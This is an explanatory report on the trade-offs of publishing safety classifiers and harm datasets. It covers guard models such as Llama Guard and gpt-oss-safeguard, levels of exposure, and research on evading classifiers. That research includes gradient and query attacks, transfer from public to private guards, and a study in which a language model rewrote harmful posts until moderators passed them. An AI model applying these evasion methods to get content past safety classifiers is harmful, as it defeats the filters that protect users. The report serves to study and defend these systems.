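# Risks and benefits of publishing safety classifiers and harm datasets

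## What are safety classifiers and harm datasets, and which are public?

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm, so that a system can block the content, label it or send it to a human reviewer. Email providers run classifiers on incoming mail, antivirus companies on files, social networks on posts and pictures, and AI companies on conversations with chatbots. A classifier that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs is called a guard model. Developers build and test classifiers with harm datasets, which are collections of harmful or borderline requests, answers, posts, images or files, usually labeled by type of harm.

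Many developers have published their classifiers, their datasets or both so that other people can use them and find their faults, but attackers can download them too. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) describes how software that detects AI-generated video becomes easier to evade as it becomes easier to obtain. The paper predates the guard models discussed below, but the same concern applies to them.

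### Scores and thresholds

A classifier gives each item x a score s(x), usually between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that x is more likely to be harmful. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold t, and the system flags x when s(x) ≥ t. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the system fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The counts here are hypothetical, but the pattern is general.

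| Threshold t | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 45 | 9 | 891 | 45% | 1% |

Raising t reduces false alarms but increases misses, and reducing both requires a better classifier. Choosing t is harder with real traffic because harmful items are usually rare. If only 1,000 messages in a million are harmful, the same classifier at t = 0.5 catches 800 of them but also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than two in a hundred flagged messages are harmful.

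One common way to choose a classifier's threshold is to limit false alarms and catch as much harmful content as possible within that limit. Anthropic did this for the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which guards its Claude models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Its researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false alarms for several collections of ordinary queries. On 5,000 real conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

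The line between allowed and blocked also moves when a developer redefines what counts as harmful. At the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Blocked questions went to an older, less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the rules its classifier works from, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced these diversions by about 85%.

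Published comparisons of guard models mostly report a single figure, F1. It combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items flagged (so the miss rate is 1 − R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the table above, F1 is 0.51 at the lowest threshold, 0.71 at the middle one and 0.67 at the highest. The F1 scores at the lowest and highest thresholds are not far apart, even though the classifier misses 5% of harmful messages at the lowest and 45% at the highest. Estimating what an attacker could get past a guard therefore requires the miss rate itself.

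### Where the score comes from

In the traditional method of training a safety classifier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples and label them under a written policy. The classifier learns the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common, without being given the policy itself, and the developer has to retrain it if the policy changes.

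Most current guard models are language models retrained for this one job. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) credits Meta's Llama Guard with setting the pattern. The guard receives a prompt, sometimes with the chatbot's answer, and a list of hazard categories. It then writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the categories violated. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Llama Guard* lists 14 categories, from violent crimes to abuse of a code interpreter.

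A model that answers in words can still supply a score. Shieldstral, a guard that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, answers a yes-or-no question about the content. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the software reads only the model's raw values for the two possible answers, z(yes) and z(no), and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no)))

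The operator can then set a threshold on s(x) in the ordinary way.

### Kinds of harm dataset

Harm datasets differ a good deal in how dangerous their contents are, so it helps to keep the kinds apart.

The mildest harm datasets contain only requests. A request for bomb-making instructions is unpleasant to read, but it doesn't include the instructions. ToxicChat, for example, consists of prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot demo. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a test set of about 5,100 prompts, roughly 7% of them toxic. XSTest, which is designed to expose false alarms, has 450 handwritten prompts, 250 of which are harmless questions containing words that often appear in harmful ones.

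Unlike datasets of requests alone, datasets that pair requests with harmful answers may contain the harmful material requested. Developers need such pairs to train a guard that screens a model's output. WildGuardMix, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, contains prompts and responses, with labels for whether each is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

Labelled posts are comments or messages from forums and social networks that annotators have marked as, for example, insulting or threatening. Real people often wrote them, which raises questions of privacy as well as harm. Image datasets contain pictures labelled in a similar way. For some categories, above all the sexual abuse of children, possessing the images is itself a crime in most countries. Some malware datasets contain malicious programs, which could infect a user's computer. Others avoid that risk by including only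 measurements of the programs, such as file size and the system functions they call.

A list of fingerprints contains no harmful content. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a known image, and a platform compares the codes of new uploads with the list to recognise copies. Perceptual hashes are designed to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or lightly edits the image. An attacker who obtained the list could learn which images the platform will recognise.

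### Five levels of exposure

The labels "public" and "private" are too coarse to describe how exposed a classifier is. Leibowicz and her co-authors held three workshops with ten people from media, technology companies, research and human rights work, and set out five levels of exposure, from most to least. The examples in the last column come from AI and online safety in late 2026.

| Exposure level | What an outsider gets | Example |
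|---|---|---|
| Published trained model | The weights, to run and inspect at will | Llama Guard 4 |
| Unlimited queries | Verdicts on as many items as they care to submit | OpenAI's free moderation service, within its rate limits |
| Published design without weights | A description from which to build something similar | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers |
| Controlled service | Verdicts for approved users, which the owner can cut off | OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images |
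| Private use | Nothing, perhaps not even the knowledge that the classifier exists | Unknown, by definition |

A classifier open to unlimited queries ranks as more exposed than one whose design is published because the attacker has less work to do. Unlimited queries let an attacker test inputs directly on the original classifier. With only the design, the attacker must find training data and computing power to rebuild it, and the copy will have somewhat different failings from the original.

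The same classifier can be at more than one level of access. Leibowicz and colleagues count a platform that acts quickly and visibly on detected content as offering open queries, because anyone can post something and see whether it stays up. A company may therefore keep its classifier's weights private and still reveal its verdicts one at a time. This applies to nearly every chatbot with a filter, since users can see when a request fails.

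### Open guard models

The choice of open-weight guards, whose trained parameters anyone may download, has grown quickly since 2023. The main families are these.

| Guard model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 to 4 | Meta | 2023–2025 | 1 to 12 billion | Text; version 4 also images |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Text; ShieldGemma 2 (2025) images |
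| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 7 billion | Text |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Text |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | Text |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 2026 | 3 billion | Text and images |
| PolicyLM | Musubi | 2026 | 1.7 billion | Text |

Most of these models are small by current AI standards. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a small forum could use it to moderate its own chat, and an attacker could run it just as easily.

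They also miss a lot of harmful content, even on fixed test sets. The recall figures in *RealGuard* (2026) imply that Llama Guard 4 missed about 36% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmful responses across several benchmarks, while WildGuard missed about 10% and 28%. Some of these misses reflect different definitions of harm. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 89 out of 100 on the responses in XSTest but only 44 on those in SafeRLHF, another public dataset. A gap that wide suggests that the SafeRLHF labels follow a different definition from Meta's. Mistral AI, which trained Shieldstral on many public datasets, likewise found that the datasets differ in their categories and labelling conventions. The miss rates therefore give only a rough idea of how often a guard fails to flag content its developer meant it to flag.

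Newer guards score better than older ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which introduces an open guard for model outputs, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averages an F1 of 83.6 over six benchmarks of harmful responses, against 65.6 for the largest ShieldGemma. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, built Qwen3Guard to report levels of risk, and an operator chooses the threshold by running it in strict or loose mode. *RealGuard* reports that the strict mode of the 4-billion-parameter version does better on SafeRLHF and the loose mode slightly better on XSTest.

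### Free services and public datasets

Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can send content to a hosted one. OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, according to its developer documentation. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so customers may need to reset thresholds they have tuned. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* notes that the service has rate limits. Commercial alternatives include Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard, both of which *BELLS-O* (2026) tested alongside the open models.

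Perspective, the best-known free hosted classifier, scores comments for toxicity. It is run by Google's Jigsaw unit, whose *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Researchers had used its scores as a standard measure, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026) draws lessons from the closure for measurement in research. Researchers who download a classifier's weights can keep using it after its owner stops hosting it.

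Developers often release a classifier's weights without its training data. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training sets of the main guard models. Meta trained the first Llama Guard on 13,997 examples from a public Anthropic dataset and its own unpublished data, and Google trained ShieldGemma on a similar mixture of 10,500. WildGuard's 86,759 training examples are public as part of WildGuardMix, and other developers have reused them. According to *Opir* (2026), PolyGuardMix extends that collection to 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. NVIDIA trained its own guard model on 514,617 examples from its Nemotron safety dataset.

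Tests of safety classifiers often use the same few datasets: the test portion of WildGuardMix, ToxicChat, XSTest, HarmBench, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 and a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022. Most have permissive licences. WildGuardMix's test set and XSTest require little more than attribution, but ToxicChat's licence prohibits commercial use.

### What the leading companies keep to themselves

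The classifiers that protect the strongest commercial models are not on these lists. Anthropic has published much about how its classifiers work, but not their weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version for production use. A detector that takes little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

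OpenAI likewise keeps its biological classifiers private, though it has let some outsiders test their effects. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with and without the classifiers before the model's release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Before that update, refusals on this test depended mostly on the private classifiers, so a way to bypass them would have mattered a great deal.

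### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI also has an internal classifier called Safety Reasoner, and in October 2025 it released a related public model, gpt-oss-safeguard. The model comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy it. The larger version has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them at a time, and it fits on one high-end graphics processor.

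The model takes two inputs, a written policy and a piece of content. It reasons through the policy in visible steps, then judges whether the content violates it. For example, a gaming forum could supply a policy against posts about cheating, and a review site could supply one against fake reviews. To change what the system blocks, the operator edits the policy, without new training data or retraining. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

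In Llama Guard and WildGuard, the developer's definition of harm is largely built into the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets that definition too. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are also public, but a platform can keep the policy it gives the model on its own servers. An attacker can then run the same model but has to guess the policy.

It is less clear how much protection a secret policy gives, because most platforms publish rules for their users, and an attacker could paste those into the model as a first guess at the policy. Secrecy also doesn't fix weaknesses in the model. A model that can't understand a message in some obscure slang will probably misjudge it under any policy. Secrecy should help most where a platform's rules are unusual or change often, and least where all platforms ban the same things.

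OpenAI's public models perform close to its private one, Safety Reasoner, on some tests but not on others. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on all of them. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the two public models 46.3% and 43.6%, and the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made them about 32%. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, the public and private models had nearly equal F1 scores of 82.9 and 82.8. Models with similar scores can still make different mistakes, and an attacker using one as a stand-in for the other would need them to make the same ones.

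OpenAI acknowledges that a dedicated classifier with tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every item is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In areas such as biology, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out anything that might be relevant, and Safety Reasoner then examines only those items. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

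Other developers have also built classifiers that accept a policy at run time. Shieldstral accepts the policy as a plain question. PolicyLM scores several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

### Two worries

A published classifier can serve as an oracle, meaning anything that tells an attacker whether a system would flag a given item. Someone with the classifier's weights can test as many versions of a message as they like on their own machine, where nobody will notice or close their account, and send only the one that passed. Anyone who downloads a dataset of harmful answers or working malware can use its contents to do harm, or to train a model to produce dangerous content instead of recognising it.

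## How does access to a classifier help someone evade it?

Evasion means changing harmful content so that a classifier passes it while it still serves its purpose. The second requirement makes evasion hard. Any spam filter will pass an email about the weather, but that email won't sell the spammer's product. The spammer wants a message that passes and keeps as much of the sales pitch as possible.

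This is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original item, x′ an altered version, s the classifier's score and t its threshold. The attacker's task is then:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′, subject to s(x′) < t

The cost c(x, x′) is what the attacker loses by using x′ in place of x. It may count the words added, or weigh some changes more heavily than others, since deleting the product's name from an advertisement does more damage than deleting an adjective.

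Attackers usually know their own costs but not how the classifier scores inputs, and each level of access reveals a different amount about the scoring. Published weights show which changes lower the score and by how much. A service that returns scores gives feedback on every attempt, while one that returns only "pass" or "block" reveals at most one bit per attempt.

### A toy spam filter

Suppose a linear spam filter adds up a fixed weight for every word in a message and flags any message that scores 5.0 or more. A spammer's message scores 6.2, and certain harmless words common in office email subtract 0.4 each. Adding three of them lowers the score to 5.0, which the filter still flags. Adding a fourth lowers it to 4.6, and the message passes. Measured by the number of words added, the smallest change that evades the filter is four words.

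A spammer who has the weights can look up four such words and do the sum on paper, without sending the filter anything.

Now suppose the spammer sees only scores, and one candidate word in 50 lowers the score. Each probe shows whether the latest word worked, so finding four useful words one at a time takes about 4 × 50 = 200 probes. Testing words in batches would take fewer.

The same method fails if the filter returns only a pass or a block. One useful word lowers the message's score from 6.2 to 5.8, but the filter still blocks it, so the spammer learns nothing. Finding four useful words by guessing random sets would take about 50⁴, or 6.25 million, tries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, avoided this problem by testing words on a different message that scores just above the threshold. If that message scores 5.2, a single useful word lowers it to 4.8 and the filter passes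 it. The spammer again needs about 200 probes, plus some to find the borderline message.

In this example, the weights save the spammer a lot of work, while scores are only slightly more useful than verdicts. Scores probably help more against a complicated classifier, where a word's effect depends on the words around it and the attacker has to work in small steps.

On a real platform, an attacker may struggle to learn even the classifier's verdict unless the platform acts on it immediately. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that an attacker learns less from a delayed reaction, particularly if the platform acts against the account without identifying the post responsible. If the platform uses the verdicts only to compile internal statistics, the attacker learns nothing.

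### With the weights

Research on this problem began by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and a spammer. The owner gains from correct verdicts and loses from mistakes. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change to a message, and so leaves a message alone if the loss from disguising it would exceed the gain.

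Their filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It weighs each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail:

weight of a word = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The weights add up, as in the toy filter, so the spammer needs changes that together cover the gap between the score and the threshold. If some changes are harder to make than others, finding the easiest sufficient set is a form of the knapsack problem. That problem is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues found a method that took half a second or less per email on average. If all words are equally easy to add, the spammer can add the most helpful ones first.

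They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words per message. With their lowest penalty for false alarms, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter to counter this attack. For each incoming email, it works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into that email, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Misses fell to 93 against added words and 164 against synonyms, but the filter had the spammer's exact costs and strategy to work from, and the spammer didn't know that the filter had changed. When the researchers ran the game for many rounds, the added-words version never settled. Words that the spammer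 relied on came to look suspicious, the spammer dropped them, and they came to look innocent again.

Naive Bayes is easy to attack because each word has one weight, which is the same in every message. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) extended the attack to classifiers without this property, including neural networks. The extended attack uses the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each feature of the item changes. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights. For a neural network, it differs from one item to the next, so the attacker makes a small change, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

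They also turned the optimisation problem around:

minimise s(x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ d

Here d is the most change the attacker will accept. If an item barely gets under the threshold, the defender can catch it by lowering the threshold slightly. In the toy example, a threshold of 4.5 would catch the message that scores 4.6. A spammer willing to add eight words would get a score of 3.0, and the operator could catch that message only by accepting many more false alarms.

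An attacker who knows the gradient still can't make every change. Biggio and colleagues tested their method on malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove it. Following the gradient can also produce items unlike anything in the training data, for which the classifier's scores mean little. They therefore added a second term to the attack, which they call mimicry, to pull the item towards known legitimate examples.

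*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises tests in which support vector machines, a family of classifiers widely used at the time, failed after as few as five modifications. Neural networks resisted the plain attack fairly well, but attackers who had full knowledge and used mimicry usually beat them. The support vector machines also failed against attackers who lacked the weights but knew the features and the type of classifier. These attackers trained a substitute classifier on a dataset a fifth the size of the original and relied on transfer, in which content altered to pass one classifier also passes another.

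### With only a pass or a block

Lowd and Meek thought it was unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the classifier. In their example, a spammer opens an email account behind the filter, sends test messages to it and sees which ones arrive. They asked how many tests the spammer needs to find a version of the spam that gets through with close to the smallest possible change.

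If a spam filter is linear and its features can take any value, a spammer can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades it, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature is instead the presence or absence of a word, and all changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. This holds even though deciding whether a particular word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

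The method for word filters starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and gradually makes it more like the spam message. Each step removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and the method keeps the change if the message still passes. It stops when no further change works.

Lowd and Meek tested this kind of attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, the median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, and the worst took about 6.5 million. More than half of the successful runs ended within 17% of the lowest cost. Roughly a sixth to a quarter of runs could not start because no exchange of words between the bodies of the two starting messages changed the filter's verdict. An attack that needs only a polynomial number of queries can therefore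 still be impractical for a spammer, who may have to send a quarter of a million test emails to disguise one advertisement.

A spammer can spread that effort over a whole campaign by looking for words that help any message get through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each of two filters. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which is also linear but learns its weights by directly separating spam from legitimate mail.

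| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Use the first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Search for the best words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The guesses were the words most frequent in published English relative to an archive of spam. They worked surprisingly well for an attack without access to the filter. But the figures in the first row come from the best of four text collections for each filter, and a spammer without feedback wouldn't know which one to choose. A spammer using the word list from news articles needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against the other filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them.

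Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek think it is reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages past a filter, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The spammer's knowledge also goes out of date when the filter is retrained. Using the word lists found by querying reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek retrained them on disguised messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test favoured the defence because the retraining and test messages drew on the same word lists. A spammer with a new list would presumably do better, at least until the next retraining.

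Similar results hold for some nonlinear classifiers. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied classifiers for which either the flagged items or the passed items form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. One example is a detector that passes everything close enough to normal traffic. For these classifiers too, an attacker needs only polynomially many queries to find an evasion that makes close to the smallest possible change to an item, even though reconstructing the whole boundary can take exponentially many. Evasion can therefore be much easier than model extraction, which means building a copy of a hidden model from its answers.

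These results assume that the filter stays fixed and that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them as often as necessary. A guard model built on a language model almost certainly doesn't have a convex region of either kind, so the theorem gives no number for it.

### Do 1,000 variations defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate?

Leibowicz and colleagues write that an attacker who can keep submitting slightly altered copies of a video will need 1,000 variations on average to defeat a detector that is 99.9% accurate.

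If each variation passes the classifier with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs an average of 1/p tries to get one through. When p is 0.001, that average is 1,000 tries. The attacker has a 63% chance of success within 1,000 tries and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

A detector's miss rate is a better starting point for estimating p than its accuracy, which counts correct verdicts on all videos, real and synthetic. If one video in a thousand is synthetic, a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, but the attacker's first try succeeds.

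Even a miss rate of 0.1% across different videos doesn't show how often variations of a single video would get through. Suppose a detector catches 999 of 1,000 synthetic videos however much noise anyone adds, and always passes the remaining one. Its miss rate is 0.1%, but adding noise never helps the attackers whose videos it catches, and the attacker with the remaining video succeeds on the first try. Similarly, a spammer who pads the message with words that have zero weight in the toy filter still has a score of 6.2 after a million variations.

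The estimate can also be far too high, because a sensible attacker learns from earlier tries instead of trying new variations at random. Such an attacker would get past the toy filter after about 200 probes, whatever its miss rate on ordinary spam. Lowd and Meek found that their maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but was easier to beat for a spammer who could query it. The spammer had to add 20 words to get past it, compared with 59 for naive Bayes.

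So 1,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum. There is better evidence for the more general claim by Leibowicz and colleagues that determined attackers will eventually beat a detector they can test without limit. But most attackers can't test a platform's classifier without limit, because the platform reacts when it catches them.

### The price of a blocked attempt

Suppose a platform closes an account after ten blocked posts. An attacker who needs 1,000 tries gets blocked 999 times and loses about 100 accounts. The spammer who probes the toy filter with a borderline message gets blocked on about 196 of 200 probes and loses about 20 accounts.

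Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing by counting all queries alike. They propose this measure instead:

cost = Q(total) × c₀ + Q(flagged) × c(flagged)

Q(total) is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of making any query. Q(flagged) is the number the classifier flags, and c(flagged) is the additional cost of each flagged query, such as a warning or a closed account. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

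The existing attacks were inefficient by this measure. Against a standard image classifier, six attacks that use only its verdict needed a median of 328 to 9,731 queries, depending on the attack, and the classifier flagged 50% to 84% of those queries.

The number of flagged queries depends largely on how an attacker searches for the classifier's threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 steps between a version of an input that passes and one that is flagged. An attacker who repeatedly halves the interval finds the threshold in about ten queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving up one step at a time from the passing side may take hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned attacks on this principle and reduced flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3.

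They also tried one of the redesigned attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The detector was a paid service with no penalty for submitting such pictures, so the researchers estimated how many accounts each attack would use up on a social network. Under Meta's rules at the time, seven violations brought a one-day ban on posting. At seven flagged queries per account, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the new one about 12.

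Needing a dozen accounts may well stop a casual attacker, but it is not much of an obstacle to an organised group that buys them in bulk. The attack also left visible distortions in the pictures.

An attack designed to make fewer flagged queries can still require many accounts, because it may make far more unflagged ones. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, note that some of these redesigned attacks make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If ten violations close an account, the 100 flagged queries would use up ten accounts. But X allowed 2,400 posts per account per day, so an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 more to make the unflagged queries. Their own method weighs both kinds of query, and in some settings it reduces the weighted total by up to 40%. A platform can therefore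 make evasion harder by limiting ordinary posts as well as by punishing violations.

Seeing a classifier's scores can help an attacker avoid the penalties for getting flagged. In a linear filter, a word has the same effect in every message, so a spammer who sees scores can test words in an innocent email and never get blocked. This works less well on more complicated classifiers, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that existing attacks based on scores start from the harmful item and get flagged constantly. They also doubt that any security-critical system would return scores to its users. But hosted moderation services do return them to developers, and anyone who runs a published model can read its scores directly.

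If a platform uses a public classifier unchanged, an attacker can test content against it on their own machine until something gets through. The attacker faces no penalties for failed attempts, and the platform doesn't see the attempts that might have warned it.

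## Does keeping a classifier private protect it?

If a platform keeps its classifier private, attackers can test content only on the platform itself. Privacy can still fail in three ways. Content altered to pass a public classifier may also pass the private one, attackers may build a good enough copy, or an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier may still make a change that gets through. Measurements so far suggest that privacy helps a lot against some attacks and very little against others.

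Secrecy protects a classifier least when the underlying model is public. For example, a small platform might run Llama Guard behind its chatbot without telling anyone. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026) describes a test that identifies from the outside which of four open-source guards a hidden system uses, and in several settings the test was always right. An attacker who identifies the guard can download it and practise attacking it.

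### Transfer from a public classifier

Suppose an attacker alters items until they pass classifier A, which is public, and then submits them to classifier B, which is private. The transfer rate is the share of these items that also pass B:

transfer rate = N(pass A and B) / N(pass A)

The transfer rate is misleading if classifier B misses a lot of harmful content anyway. If 100 altered posts pass classifier A and 50 of them also pass B, the transfer rate is 50%. But if B would have missed 35 of the 100 posts in their original form, the alterations added only about 15 misses among the other 65, or 23%. Researchers calculate the rate in different ways, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

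The toy spam filter shows why an attack on one filter can transfer to another. A second filter might also give the spammer's message a score of 6.2 but have learned only half of the same harmless words. Adding four words chosen for the first filter lowers the score there to 4.6, but only two of them count in the second filter, which still blocks the message at 5.4. If the spammer adds eight words, four count in the second filter and the message passes both. Transfer therefore depends on how much the two filters have in common and how much damage to the message the spammer will accept.

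Several developers have trained guard models on the same public datasets, such as WildGuardMix, and many guard models start from the same few open language models. If a base model can't follow some kind of slang, guards built on it will probably struggle with it too. Even unrelated models can make the same mistake when the content is hard to interpret. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which transfer fell substantially when the two models differed in training data, class balance or architecture.

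### Attacks built on one model's internals

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, tested whether texts altered to fool small toxicity classifiers also fool Llama Guard 2, which is more than 60 times their size. They used the small models' gradients to choose which words to replace. Of the altered texts that fooled a small model, 1.8–3.1% also fooled Llama Guard 2 on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and 8.3–14.6% did on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. A direct attack using Llama Guard 2's own weights succeeded on about 80% of ToxiGen statements. That figure seems to include statements the model already misclassified before they were altered, since it classified only 69% of the unaltered statements correctly.

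The Jigsaw transfer rate is less reassuring than it looks because it is weak evidence about evasion. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also counted an attack as successful if it made a classifier flag a harmless comment. Only 583 of their 7,400 Jigsaw comments were toxic, so at least three quarters of the successful attacks must have been on harmless ones. Meta's categories of harm don't cover ordinary rudeness, so Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the toxic comments even before they were altered. The alterations could therefore help very few toxic comments evade it.

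The results for toxic texts alone are less reassuring. Transfer was 18.9–26.3% on Jigsaw, probably based on fewer than 40 comments, and 30.8–42.2% on ToxiGen, where the hateful statements do match one of Llama Guard's categories. Someone trying to get hate speech past a private guard would likely see a transfer rate closer to ToxiGen's.

Attacks transferred much less between guards that screen images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) slightly altered harmless pictures so that a guard would flag them. The changes worked on the guard they were made for in 75.6–85.9% of cases, and on three other guards in only 0.7–3.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards' vision encoders, the parts that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. Each guard had a different encoder, and the attack was tuned to one.

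This experiment caused false alarms, so it is only indirect evidence about misses. The researchers also didn't try to achieve transfer. They imagined a company sabotaging a competitor's service, and such a company wouldn't want the pictures to set off its own guard. An attacker who wanted transfer could design the changes differently and would probably do better.

### Rewording that many models misread

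Much more of the attack survived when *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used rewording. The study began with 5,002 real posts, including spam, gambling advertisements, pornography and abuse, that moderation on Chinese platforms had missed until users reported them. A language model rewrote the posts over twelve rounds, with feedback from the moderator after each. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator passed it and the harmful meaning was still recognisable.

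Jian and colleagues tested whether rewrites made for one moderator also worked on others, using three general-purpose language models instructed to moderate. They gave 1,000 rewrites made for each moderator to the other two. The rewrites were 65.7–73.2% as successful there as on the moderator they were made for.

The moderators missed about a third of the posts in their original form, so the rewriting explains only part of that success.

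| Moderator | Missed, original posts | Missed, rewritten for another moderator | Missed, rewritten for this moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

Rewriting a post to evade one moderator raised a different moderator's miss rate by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with 36 to 41 points when the post was rewritten for that moderator. On this measure, about 40–50% of the benefit transferred, which is a lot given that the attacker had never tested those rewrites on the second moderator. However, the same language model did all the rewriting, so its attacks on different moderators may have resembled each other more than attacks by different people would.

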